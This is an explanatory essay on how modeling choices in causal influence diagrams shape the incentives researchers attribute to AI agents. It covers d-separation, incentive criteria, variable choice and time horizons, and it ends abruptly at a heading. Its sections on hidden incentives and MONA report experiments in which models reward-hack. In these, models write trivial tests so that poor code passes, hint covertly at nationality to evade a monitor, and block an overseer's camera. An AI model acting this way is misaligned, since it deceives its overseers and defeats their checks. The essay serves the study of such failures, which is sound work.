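# How modeling choices in causal influence diagrams decide an agent's apparent incentives

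## Causal influence diagrams and the incentives read from them

A causal influence diagram, or CID, is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes are variables that represent what an agent can choose, what the modeler takes it to want, and other relevant features of its surroundings. Its arrows run from causes to effects, except that an arrow into a decision represents information the agent has when it chooses. Researchers in AI safety use these graphs to find out what a system would gain by doing, such as whether a program that recommends posts benefits from changing its users' opinions, or whether a system does better if nobody can switch it off. They can use theorems to answer many of these questions from the pattern of arrows alone, without any numbers or knowledge of the system's internals.

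But a modeler has to draw the graph first. Choosing different variables, adding or removing an arrow, or labelling a node as a decision instead of a chance event can reverse the conclusion about an agent's incentives, and the theorems do not determine which graph is right.

### Nodes, arrows and policies

Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in a post from their series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, use a homely example. Mr Jones decides whether to water his lawn. He has read the weather forecast, and he knows whether his newspaper arrived this morning. How green the grass turns out depends on the watering and on the weather. With dashed arrows for information, the graph is:

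- weather → forecast
- weather → grass
- sprinkler → grass
- forecast ⇢ sprinkler
- newspaper ⇢ sprinkler

The sprinkler is a decision node. The grass is a utility node, a number Mr Jones wants to maximize. Weather, forecast and newspaper are chance nodes (some papers call them structure nodes), whose values Mr Jones does not choose. The two dashed arrows are information links. No link runs from the weather to the sprinkler, because Mr Jones sees only the forecast. The graph cannot contain a loop, so he cannot observe how green the grass became before deciding whether to water it.

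*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) adds quantities to the diagram by defining a structural causal influence model, or SCIM. A SCIM consists of the graph, a noise variable for each node, a function for each node other than the decision, and a probability distribution over the noise. Each function computes its variable from the variable's direct causes and its noise. The noise variables are independent of one another and are the model's only source of randomness. Once their values and the decision are fixed, the functions determine every other variable.

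The agent chooses a policy, a rule that takes the information supplied by the information links and returns a choice, possibly at random. An optimal policy maximizes expected utility, where utility is the sum of all the utility nodes. There can be several optimal policies, and two of the definitions below set a condition that must hold for all of them.

### From advising a decision-maker to predicting one

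Influence diagrams originally had nothing to do with machine learning. According to *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, analysts first used them in 1973 to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and to estimate the value of the information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency was collecting. The usual tool, a decision tree, needs a separate branch for every combination of events, and there were far too many combinations to draw. Ronald Howard and James Matheson wrote the article that made influence diagrams standard in decision analysis, the discipline that helps people structure hard choices. Their *Influence Diagram Retrospective* credits the diagram with showing the order of decisions and who knows what when in a single picture.

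In these early diagrams, an arrow into a chance node meant only that one variable was probabilistically relevant to another. Heckerman and Shachter (1994) observed in *A Decision-Based View of Causality* that decision analysts had avoided the word "cause" largely because nobody had given them a precise definition. They used a bet on a fair coin to show what a diagram without causal arrows can miss. You win with probability one half whether you bet heads or tails, so an ordinary influence diagram that leaves out the coin needs no arrow from the bet to winning. Yet on any particular toss, your bet determines whether you win. Heckerman and Shachter therefore also required that, once a variable's parents in the graph take given values, the variable must come out the same whatever the decision-maker does. They called a diagram that meets this requirement a causal influence diagram.

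AI safety research adopted the name and tightened the condition. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) and *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) require every arrow to be causal, including those upstream of the decision, which the older condition barely constrains. Both papers also use the diagram to predict the behaviour of a machine learning system trained to optimize an objective, whereas the classic diagram helps a decision-maker decide.

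The change affects where the decision node goes. Shachter's *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* gives the example of a medical screening test. The patient's treatment is a decision node if she draws the diagram, but a chance node if her health care provider draws it, because the provider is uncertain what someone else will choose. An incentive analyst assigns the decision node to the agent being studied and does not appear in the diagram. This helps predict the agent's behavior only if the agent is good at getting what it wants. Carey and colleagues assume an agent "smart enough" to do what serves its goals, and they call the resulting predictions imperfect.

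The method is still in use. For example, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses CIDs to state the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

### Interventions and d-separation

Reading a graph relies heavily on the idea of an intervention, which comes from the theory of causality. An intervention, written do(*X* = *x*), replaces a variable's function with a fixed value and leaves every other function unchanged. Shachter illustrates this with a fuel gauge. A full tank makes the gauge read full, so someone who sees the needle learns about the tank, but pushing the needle up with a finger doesn't change how much fuel is in it. Influence travels only in the direction of the arrows, but information can also travel against them. A soft intervention replaces a variable's function with another function instead of a constant.

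The timing of an intervention matters when the model contains an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes interventions made before the agent settles on a policy, which the agent can adapt to, from those made after its policy is fixed.

Interventions can also be nested. Carey and colleagues imagine a lecturer considering whether to put a lecture online. Doing so may change test results directly, because students can rewatch the lecture, and indirectly, because fewer students attend. One can isolate the indirect effect by supposing that the lecture stays offline but attendance is what it would have been had the lecture gone online. The test result in that situation is a nested counterfactual. No one could observe it, but the functions and noise in a SCIM determine it exactly.

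The other idea is d-separation, a test for whether learning one variable could tell you anything about another, given what you already know. Take any path between the two, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and look at the nodes in between. There are three patterns:

- In a chain, *A* → *B* → *C*, knowing *B* blocks the path. Shachter's example is a stock price for which yesterday's value adds nothing about tomorrow once you have today's.
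- In a fork, *A* ← *B* → *C*, knowing the common cause *B* blocks the path too. If you know the actual weather, and also whether Mr Jones watered, the forecast carries no further news about the grass. (Without the second fact it still would, through the chain forecast ⇢ sprinkler → grass.)
- In a collider, *A* → *B* ← *C*, the path is blocked until you learn *B* or something downstream of *B*. A cold and a cat allergy are unrelated until you start sneezing. After that, scratches on your host's furniture point to a cat and make the cold less likely.

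Two variables are d-separated when every path between them is blocked. They are then independent for all parameter values of the model. If any path is open, they are dependent for at least some parameter values.

An observation is requisite if it is d-connected (that is, not d-separated) to a utility node downstream of the decision, given the decision and the other observations. The forecast is requisite because the path forecast ← weather → grass is a fork, and Mr Jones has not seen the weather. The newspaper is not requisite, because both of its paths to the grass are blocked. The path newspaper → sprinkler → grass is a chain, which the known sprinkler setting blocks. On the path newspaper → sprinkler ← forecast ← weather → grass, the sprinkler is a collider, so knowing its setting opens the path there, but the forecast is also known and blocks it. Deleting all information links from nonrequisite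 observations, here just the newspaper's, yields the minimal reduction of the graph. An agent can always do as well as possible using only the remaining links.

### Four incentives

*Agent Incentives* defines four notions on this basis, two about information and two about control.

A variable has value of information if observing it before choosing would raise the agent's best attainable expected utility. The idea goes back to Howard in the 1960s, and decision analysts interpret the increase as the most you should pay a clairvoyant to tell you the variable's value. The concept applies only to variables that the decision does not affect. The weather has value of information for Mr Jones, and because he cannot observe it before choosing, the forecast does too.

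A response incentive is present on a variable when every optimal policy changes its decision in response to some change in that variable. These changes are late interventions, made with the policy already in place. Mr Jones's watering responds to the forecast and, through it, to the weather. An agent can have a response incentive on a variable even when observing that variable would not help it. For example, a program that predicts students' grades from the school they attended may respond to race, if race affects which school a student goes to, even though knowing a student's race would not improve its predictions. Safety researchers often want a response incentive, for instance on a shutdown command, but in questions of fairness it is usually a concern.

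Value of control is the counterpart of value of information. A variable has value of control if the agent could attain higher expected utility by choosing that variable's function. Mr Jones would benefit from controlling the weather, and also from controlling the forecast, because he could make it more accurate.

As a guide to behaviour this casts too wide a net, and Carey and colleagues objected to it on that ground. A chess program would always profit from its opponent's immediate resignation, whether or not it has any means of bringing that about. Their remedy, in its current form, is the instrumental control incentive, which is present on a variable when the agent's choice affects its expected utility by way of that variable. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain it by giving the agent two copies of its decision. One copy acts on the world only through the variable in question, and the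 other acts in every other way. If the first copy makes a difference to utility, the incentive is there. In symbols, an instrumental control incentive on *X* requires that for every optimal policy there be some alternative decision *d* with

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d} \mid \text{observations}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{observations}]$$

for some set of observations that can occur. On the left is a nested counterfactual: the utility that results when *X* takes the value it would have had under *d* and nothing else about the decision changes. Mere side effects do not count. An agent whose every optimal policy happens to alter *X* has no such incentive if *X* leads to nothing in its utility.

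Each notion has a graphical criterion. A graph admits an incentive if at least one set of functions and probabilities compatible with it produces the incentive, and for a graph with one decision the tests are these:

| Incentive on *X* | The graph admits it exactly when | In Mr Jones's graph |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | *X* is not downstream of the decision and would be a requisite observation if an information link from *X* were added | weather, forecast |
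| Response incentive | the minimal reduction has a directed path from *X* to the decision | weather, forecast |
| Value of control | the minimal reduction has a directed path from *X* to a utility node | weather, forecast, grass |
| Instrumental control incentive | the graph has a directed path from the decision through *X* to a utility node (*X* may be the end of the path) | grass |

Older papers use different terms. The 2019 paper uses "observation incentive" for value of information and "intervention incentive" for value of control, and the 2020 paper uses "control incentive" where later work uses "instrumental control incentive".

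The restriction to one decision still allows the analysis of many agents that act repeatedly, because an agent's whole policy can often be treated as a single choice. The analysis then no longer shows which of the agent's actions an incentive belongs to. Settings with several agents need more care. A lone decision-maker never loses by having more information, since it can ignore whatever is unhelpful. Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out that this fails among agents who adapt to one another, because an adversary who knows that you know more may play more cautiously and leave you worse off.

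### What a verdict from the graph means

Everitt and colleagues prove that all four criteria are sound and complete. Soundness means that if the graph has no path that meets a criterion, the incentive is absent under every set of functions and probabilities that fits the graph. Completeness means that if the graph has such a path, at least one of those sets produces the incentive. So no test that uses the graph alone can correctly rule out more incentives. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) rightly describes the criteria as ways of ruling incentives out, which are complete in that they do so whenever the graph permits.

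For value of information, completeness was harder to prove than soundness, which follows from d-separation and was known by around 2000. An open path means that utility can depend on the observation, but not that the agent can use the observation to increase utility. To prove completeness, Everitt and colleagues had to construct, for each graph that passes the test, a model in which the observation raises the utility that the best policy attains. An earlier attempt by Nielsen and Jensen had missed that step.

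A verdict of "no incentive" is a guarantee that holds whatever numbers are assigned to the diagram, while "incentive" means only that the arrows do not exclude one. Shachter likewise observes that graphical models in general commit their author to strong statements about what is irrelevant but only weak ones about what is relevant. A positive verdict also does not distinguish an incentive worth a billionth of a unit of utility from one that dominates everything the agent does. The theorem therefore does not show that a system will manipulate its users just because its diagram has a path from a decision through "user opinion" to "clicks".

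### A mouse on ice

We can put numbers on this with a small example that *Discovering Agents* uses to introduce a method for detecting agents. A mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can choose to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 otherwise. The graph is a single chain, choice → position → utility.

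If the mouse goes right, it can get the cheese in two ways. It arrives on the right and the cheese is there (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675), or it slips to the left and the cheese is there (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025). The total probability is 0.7. Going left gives 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3, so the optimal policy is to go right.

Position lies on the path from choice to utility, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on position. With these particular numbers, the mouse has that incentive because changing its position alone would change its expected utility. Under the optimal policy it expects 0.7, but it would expect 0.3 if its position were the one that going left would have produced.

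In this graph, the choice affects utility only through position, so the nested counterfactual gives the same result as simply having the mouse go left. The two differ if going right also takes effort that lowers utility by 0.1, which adds an arrow straight from choice to utility. Going right is then worth 0.6 and going left still 0.3. The nested counterfactual subtracts the effort of going right but puts the mouse where going left would have taken it, which gives 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The effect of the choice on position therefore accounts for 0.4 of the 0.6, rather than the 0.3 found by comparing 0.6 with 0.3 directly.

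If the ice in the version without effort is worse, so that the mouse slips half the time, both choices are worth 0.5, and the counterfactual position also gives 0.5. The incentive disappears, even though the graph is the same and still admits it.

If the mouse could set its position directly, it would choose the right and expect a utility of 0.9, so position has a value of control of 0.2. Value of information requires a variable to observe, and the chain has no candidate because the cheese's location is part of the utility node's noise. Giving the cheese its own node, with an arrow to utility, doesn't change the mouse's expected utility, but it lets us ask about incentives on the cheese's location. A mouse that saw the cheese before moving would head for it and succeed with probability 0.75, so the location has a value of information of 0.05. Once we add an information link from the cheese,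 every optimal policy follows the cheese, so there is also a response incentive on its location.

### What licenses the graph

The results so far are theorems about a graph. The theorems are not in dispute, but the graph may be wrong. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires the causal relationships to be known, and add that these often follow from the design of the agent and its objective. That is reasonable for the parts that engineers build, such as which inputs reach the system and which quantity the training rewards, but the design reveals less about users, markets and overseers. Kenton and colleagues say more bluntly that, in their experience, the causal model is often "just assumed by the modeler without much justification", and mistakes in it lead to mistakes in the safety analysis.

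Findings that an agent has no incentive are the most vulnerable to modeling errors, because they are inferred from the absence of a path, and therefore from missing edges. As *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) points out, those missing edges are where a causal diagram's assumptions lie. Automating the diagram's construction moves this problem to an earlier step but doesn't remove it. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) offers an algorithm that builds an influence diagram by working out where the value nodes go, but the algorithm starts from an already accepted causal graph of the other variables.

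Structural errors can also go unnoticed for years, even by competent people with money at stake. Shachter recounts that the accepted model of bidding for contracts, published in 1956, contained a hidden assumption that once you know your own bid, your competitors' bids give no further information about the contract's value. Oil companies overpaid by many millions of dollars for leases on the Gulf Coast before three analysts found the mistake in 1971.

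Heckerman and Shachter treat a diagram as a record of a particular decision-maker's beliefs, and those beliefs are what justify it. If one person thinks that smoking causes lung cancer and another thinks that a gene causes both the cancer and the wish to smoke, their graphs will differ, but both people are "correct" as long as each decides in line with what they believe. This is reasonable when the person who supplies the graph will also act on it. It doesn't work for an analyst who draws the graph for someone else's recommender system and reports that the system has no incentive to manipulate anybody. The analyst may sincerely believe in every arrow and still be wrong about the system, so the graph needs a justification beyond the analyst's beliefs.

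## Choosing the variables, the level of detail and the time span

A modeler starts by deciding which features of a situation get a node. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) argue that once the modeler has picked the variables, the world determines how they affect one another, so an experiment can in principle show that an arrow is wrong. No experiment can refute a list of variables in the same way, because there is no uniquely correct list. Halpern and Hitchcock still think that a modeler can defend a list and a critic can attack it, since a bad list leads to inaccurate or misleading predictions about interventions. Their paper is about when one event counts as the cause of another, but the argument applies to incentives too, because the definitions of incentives also rest on interventions.

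### What makes a good variable

Kenton and colleagues give rules for choosing variables. It should be clear how to measure and set each variable. Its values should cover every possible outcome, and no two should be able to hold at once. The variables should also be logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another.

Decision analysts have long used a version of the rule about measurement, called the clarity test or clairvoyant test. A variable passes if a clairvoyant who knows every past and future fact, but exercises no judgment, could report its value without asking what you meant. "The user's answer to this survey question on 1 June, on a seven-point scale" passes, but "whether the feed radicalized the user" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as radicalizing.

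A variable can pass the clarity test even if it is unclear what setting it would mean. This didn't matter in early influence diagrams, whose arrows into chance nodes showed only relevance, but it matters in an incentive analysis because an instrumental control incentive depends on what would happen to utility if the variable took a different value. Total cholesterol, for example, passes the test because a laboratory can report it to the decimal. But it is the sum of several kinds of cholesterol, of which one (LDL) promotes heart disease and another (HDL) does not. "Raise total cholesterol by ten points" therefore describes several interventions with different results. Philosophers of causation, including James Woodward, have used this case to argue for choosing variables so that intervening on them has one definite effect.

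Which values a variable needs depends on the other variables in the graph. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a homeowner whose front door is stuck and opens only to a solid push. If the modeler only cares whether the door opens, the values "solid push" and "no solid push" are enough. If there is also a burglar alarm that any push sets off, the modeler needs a third value for an ordinary push. A variable's values may also apply only under certain conditions. For example, a variable that records whether a user liked a recommended post has no value for a user who has left the site, so an analyst who uses it can't represent a recommender that drives users away.

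Variables in a causal model must be logically independent, and this rule is easier to break than it sounds. Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of Martha, who says "hello" loudly. No one can intervene to make her say it loudly without saying it, so "Martha says hello" and "Martha says hello loudly" can't be two separate variables. The same goes for "total clicks" and "clicks on political posts", which an analyst might well draw as separate nodes.

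Accounting identities cause similar trouble. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) discusses a standard economics problem in which a consumer lives for two periods. The consumer has only one free choice, how much to consume today, because savings are whatever is left and the best policy in the last period is to spend everything. A modeler who drew today's consumption, savings and tomorrow's consumption as three unconstrained decisions would let the consumer spend the same money twice.

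A modeler can always add another variable, so they also need a reason to stop. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest checking whether the verdict stops changing as the model grows. In one of their examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If the model has variables only for the two throws and the shattering, both throws count as causes. If the modeler adds variables for whether each rock hits the bottle, only Suzy's throw counts. By contrast, adding a small brush fire between a lightning strike and a forest fire doesn't change the verdict, because the new variable lies on an existing path. They conjecture that new variables alter a verdict about causes only when they alter the pattern of paths, but they did not have a full mathematical account of when this holds. The question is simpler for instrumental control incentives, because the graphical criterion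 depends only on directed paths.

### Leaving a variable out

Suppose a program recommends posts and its utility is the number of clicks. The posts affect clicks directly and also by changing the user's opinions:

- post → opinion
- opinion → clicks
- post → clicks

This graph admits an instrumental control incentive on opinion. If the modeler leaves opinion out, only post → clicks remains, and that arrow now covers both the direct route and the route through opinion. Nothing in the smaller graph is false. It still admits an incentive on clicks, but it can't show one on opinion, because opinion has no node. A reader could mistake the missing node for a finding that the program has no incentive to change opinions.

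A modeler can usually remove a chance node without changing which other nodes the agent has an instrumental control incentive on, as long as they draw an arrow from each of the removed node's parents to each of its children. This shortens the directed paths through the removed node without breaking them, and it creates no directed path between nodes that didn't already have one.

Leaving out those replacement arrows leads to a wrong conclusion about incentives. Suppose posts change the user's mood, mood changes opinions, and opinions change clicks. The modeler drops mood because it is hard to measure, and doesn't draw an arrow from post to opinion because posts affect opinion only through mood. Opinion is then no longer downstream of the decision, so the graph rules out an instrumental control incentive on opinion, even though the real system may have one.

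### Merging variables

Merging causes the opposite mistake. Imagine a news site where a program chooses which political headline to show in a side panel, and its utility is the number of clicks on the sports pages. The headline changes the reader's political opinion, which has no effect on sports clicks. The reader's interest in sport does affect them, but the headline doesn't affect that interest. The graph has two separate pieces:

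- headline → political opinion
- interest in sport → sports clicks

There is no directed path from the headline to the clicks, so the program has no instrumental control incentive on any variable. If the modeler merges political opinion and interest in sport into one node called "user interests", the graph becomes headline → user interests → sports clicks and admits an incentive to control the user's interests.

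If the merged node records both original values, the program still has no actual incentive, because sports clicks depend only on the part that the headline can't change, but the graph no longer shows this. Merging can add directed paths but can't remove them, provided that the merged graph has no loops. So if the merged graph rules out an instrumental control incentive on the merged node, the detailed graph rules it out for each of the variables inside. If the merged graph admits an incentive, that may be only because the variables were merged.

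The problem is worse if the merged node is a single number. Suppose headline 1 sets political opinion to 1 and headline 0 sets it to 0. Interest in sport is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a reader clicks exactly when it is 1. An analyst records only the sum of the two variables and calls it "engagement". In data from a period when the site chose headlines at random, readers with engagement 0 never click, readers with engagement 1 click half the time, and readers with engagement 2 always click. If the analyst treats these rates as the effect of engagement on clicks, switching from headline 0 to headline 1 appears to raise the click rate from 1/4 to 3/4, although the true rate is 1/2 with either headline. Engagement, like total cholesterol, is easy to measure, but "setting engagement to 1" is ambiguous because either political opinion or interest in sport could be the variable set to 1.

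Kenton and colleagues show how to merge nodes more carefully, using the example of a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. They start with two rounds and remove the first round's choice and reward, but keep their influence on how the program chooses later. They then merge the rules that govern the two rounds into one node. Observing this node means observing the second round's rule, while setting it means setting the rule in both rounds.

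### How the list of variables decides the type of a node

Whether a node is a decision, a utility or a chance node depends on which other variables are in the graph. Kenton and colleagues assign the types by experiment. Roughly, a variable is a decision if the rule that produces it adapts when its consequences change, and a utility if the agent adapts to changes in how the variable comes about, even when the variable affects nothing else.

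They illustrate this with three variables, which are a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer itself, and whether its reading is correct. One modeler includes all three. The designer would draw a different blueprint if the workshop interpreted blueprints differently, or if people measured temperature on another scale. The blueprint is therefore a decision, correctness is a utility, and the thermometer is a chance node in between. A second modeler leaves out the blueprint. A change of scale would now lead to a different thermometer, so the thermometer is the decision. A third modeler keeps the blueprint but leaves out correctness. In this model, the designer chooses a blueprint to get a certain kind of thermometer, so the thermometer is the utility.

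All three graphs are accurate. In general, if the modeler omits a utility, its parents are labeled as utilities instead, and if the modeler omits a decision, its children are labeled as decisions. This matters when someone reads a diagram as a description of a system's goals. An analyst who leaves out a company's revenue may label clicks as the utility, and will then be unable to tell whether the system pursues clicks for their own sake or as a means to revenue. Adding detail can also mislead. For actor-critic systems, a common training setup, Kenton and colleagues find that a coarse graph shows the expected incentives, while a plausible but mistaken finer graph hides them.

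### Where the diagram stops in time

Some variables merge events that happen at different times. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a careless camper who will go camping in early June unless there is a forest fire in May. If he goes, he will leave his campfire unattended and start a forest fire. A single variable for "forest fire" would be both a cause and an effect of the trip, which creates a loop. The equations would also contradict each other, because he goes if and only if there is no fire, and there is a fire if and only if he goes. Giving the variable three values (no fire, fire in May, fire in June) makes the equations consistent, but they then imply that starting a fire in June would cause him to go camping. Using separate variables for a fire in May and a fire in June avoids these problems.

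The user's opinion influences which posts a recommender picks, and those posts influence the user's opinion, so the diagram also needs separate nodes for the user's opinion before and after the recommendation.

Once the variables have dates, the modeler has to choose the last period to include. Suppose the consumer from the two-period problem starts with 10 units of money, earns no interest or later income, and values both periods equally, with each extra unit of consumption in a period worth less than the last. A diagram of the first period alone has arrows from consumption to savings and from consumption to today's utility. Both arrows are correct, but no path leads from savings to utility, so there is no instrumental control incentive on savings, and the optimal policy is to consume all 10 units. Adding the second period creates the path consumption → savings → later utility. The graph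 now admits an incentive on savings, and the optimal policy is to consume 5 units in each period.

Benthall and Lujan call savings a "bridge" between the two periods. They solve the second period first, to find how much utility each level of resources will bring, and use the result to solve the first. A one-period diagram can therefore be adequate if it includes a utility node for the value of whatever carries over to the next period.

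A modeler chooses both how far into the future to model the world and how far into the future the agent's utility extends. Engineers can shorten the second span by training a system to maximize only its immediate reward. Researchers call such a system myopic. Its actions still affect later states, but later rewards are no longer utility nodes for those actions, so the paths to them no longer count toward the agent's incentives. This works only if the training process ignores later rewards.

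### An outer loop that looks further ahead

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, ran experiments on an early version of this question. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. For example, a system that predicts what users will click can become more accurate by modeling its users better or by making them more predictable. Krueger and colleagues say an incentive for a behavior is present when the behavior would improve performance, and hidden when the learner behaves as if the incentive were absent. They studied changes to the training process that reveal a hidden incentive.

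The first two tests were deliberately simple. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero. Zero is the best prediction for each at the current step, but predicting more than 0.5 for the first number removes the randomness from the second at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 raises the expected squared error on the first number by about 0.25 now and reduces the error on the second number later.

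The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more than cooperating on the current step, but always cooperating earns 0 per step, while always defecting earns −1/2. A one-step diagram has a path from the current move only to the current reward, so the optimal decision there is to defect. A two-step diagram adds a path from that move to the next reward. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent to maximize the current reward alone, so they wanted it to defect.

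With ordinary training, learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best-performing 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The inner learners were still myopic and the performance measure was the same, but large populations often failed the tests. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent copying.

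One explanation is that the outer loop selects over a longer period than the inner learner does, so it favors learners that happened to improve their own future. This fits what Krueger and colleagues found when they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximized total reward over each interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step. But population-based training produced cooperation even with one-step intervals. To explain this, they propose that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated last time, so cooperation coincides with high rewards even though it doesn't cause them on the current step. They tested this explanation using Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, with no outer loop. When they set up the agent's starting state and first memory in a particular way, it learned to cooperate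 most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, but without that setup it always learned to defect.

A modeler who drew the one-step diagram because the training objective was myopic would have expected defection in every case. With the first mechanism, the modeler's mistake is choosing too short a time span, because the process that selects the learners rewards outcomes the diagram leaves out. The second mechanism is not a problem of time span, since a longer diagram would not explain why a learner mistakes a correlation for an effect.

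Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through copies of the environment. If a learner gives up reward now, the benefit goes to whichever learner comes next, which breaks the path from the first learner's action to its own later rewards. Swapping reduced failures in the simple tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, although with 10 learners and one-step intervals, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

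Their last experiment simulated a news recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users became more or less likely to return depending on how much the article interested them. Over 20 trials with 20 learners each, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner and changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. But population-based training produced more shift than ordinary training only among learners with accuracy above 60%, and it produced less among weaker learners. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift here. The simulation was built so that its user population shifts, so the experiment is evidence about how training can amplify such a shift, not about how easily real readers change.

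### Shortening the horizon on purpose

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) limited the time span of optimization as a safety measure. Their training method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system gets high reward through a plan that its designers wouldn't want and that needs at least two steps. Training reinforces each action only for its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later.

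Farquhar and colleagues' two diagrams contain the same chain of events. An action affects the current state, each state affects the next, and each state affects a reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, all these rewards are utility nodes for the action, so directed paths run from the action through every later state to a utility node. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval are utility nodes. Farquhar and colleagues conclude from the path criterion that a MONA agent has an instrumental control incentive on the current state, the immediate reward and the approval, but not on any later state or reward. Strictly, the criterion shows only that the first three incentives are possible, but it guarantees the absence of the others, and MONA relies on that absence.

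Experimenters compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, using the same rewards for both methods. In the first task, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then code, which the experimenters scored against those tests. Another model checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and poor code that passed them. The model trained with MONA received a lower reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

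In the second task, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, the correct decision matched the applicant's nationality every time but the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, while triggering almost no penalties. It had learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the experimenters changed only the nationality, its performance dropped sharply. The model trained with MONA showed no such drop, and its score was about the best possible without using nationality.

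The third task, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01, so an agent can get more reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized. The one-step agent pushed in a single box as intended, but agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When they added noise to the approval score, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with a lot of noise they found a horizon at which it did the task without blocking the camera.

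These results support the diagrams' predictions, but the diagrams don't specify what the overseer approves of. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval score equals the future reward that the best possible policy would earn, a MONA agent behaves exactly like an optimal agent with a long horizon. In Camera Dropbox, such a score would lead the agent to block the camera, since that earns the most reward. Their experiment based the score on a policy that does what the designers intended. The diagram is the same in both cases and shows no incentive on later states. A modeler therefore can't infer from a one-step diagram that an agent will behave short-sightedly or safely.

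The MONA diagram is also wrong if the approval depends on what actually happens later. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task by letting a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and using the result as the approval score. The model again learned to hint at nationality in its summaries, and the fixed copy responded to the hints. The diagram lacks the resulting path from the summary through the later decision to the approval. If the overseer is a person, it also omits their beliefs, which mediate between the state and the approval. Adding a node for those beliefs shows that the graph admits an incentive to influence them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA leaves the agent with an incentive to manipulate the source of its approval.

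The MONA paper also notes that its method doesn't prevent one-step hacks, such as code that checks for the expected test cases and prints the stored answers. The designer must therefore make each step small enough for the overseer to judge. The method gives up good strategies that the overseer wouldn't recognize as good. The paper didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because the harm those systems could do was still limited. Removing an incentive also doesn't rule out the behavior, because an agent can stumble into the first half of a hack if that half happens to be rewarded immediately. A longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

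*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the public version of the third task and confirms the difference between MONA and ordinary training when the agent is a neural network. It also adds several ways of learning the approval score to begin measuring how much the score can depend on outcomes before MONA reverts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

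## Deciding which parts are agents and what they choose

All four incentive criteria refer to a decision node, so labeling a node "decision" does much to determine which incentives the graph admits. In the chain post → opinion → clicks, if a recommender picks the post to get clicks, the post is a decision, clicks are the utility, and the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on opinion. If a random number generator picks the post, the arrows stay the same, but the post is a chance node and the graph has no incentives. If a recommender picks the post and the modeler also treats the user's click as a choice the user makes for their own reasons, the diagram has two agents, and the single-agent criteria no longer apply.

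With a real AI system, it's often unclear what to label as the agent. It could be the trained network, one component of it, the training process, or the company that runs it. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues propose an experiment for identifying the agent.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

Roughly, "Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets a price to maximize profit qualifies, because it would probably choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe does not qualify, because it wouldn't have been bigger if the pipe had been wider.

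The rock shows why the definition depends on what a system would do in other circumstances. Orseau and colleagues had earlier proposed counting a system as an agent if describing it as an optimizer gives a shorter description of its behavior. Kenton and colleagues object that this test depends only on what the system actually does, so it may count the rock as an agent. The test also fails for very simple systems, because the description of a single yes-or-no choice can't be any shorter.

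### Mechanism nodes

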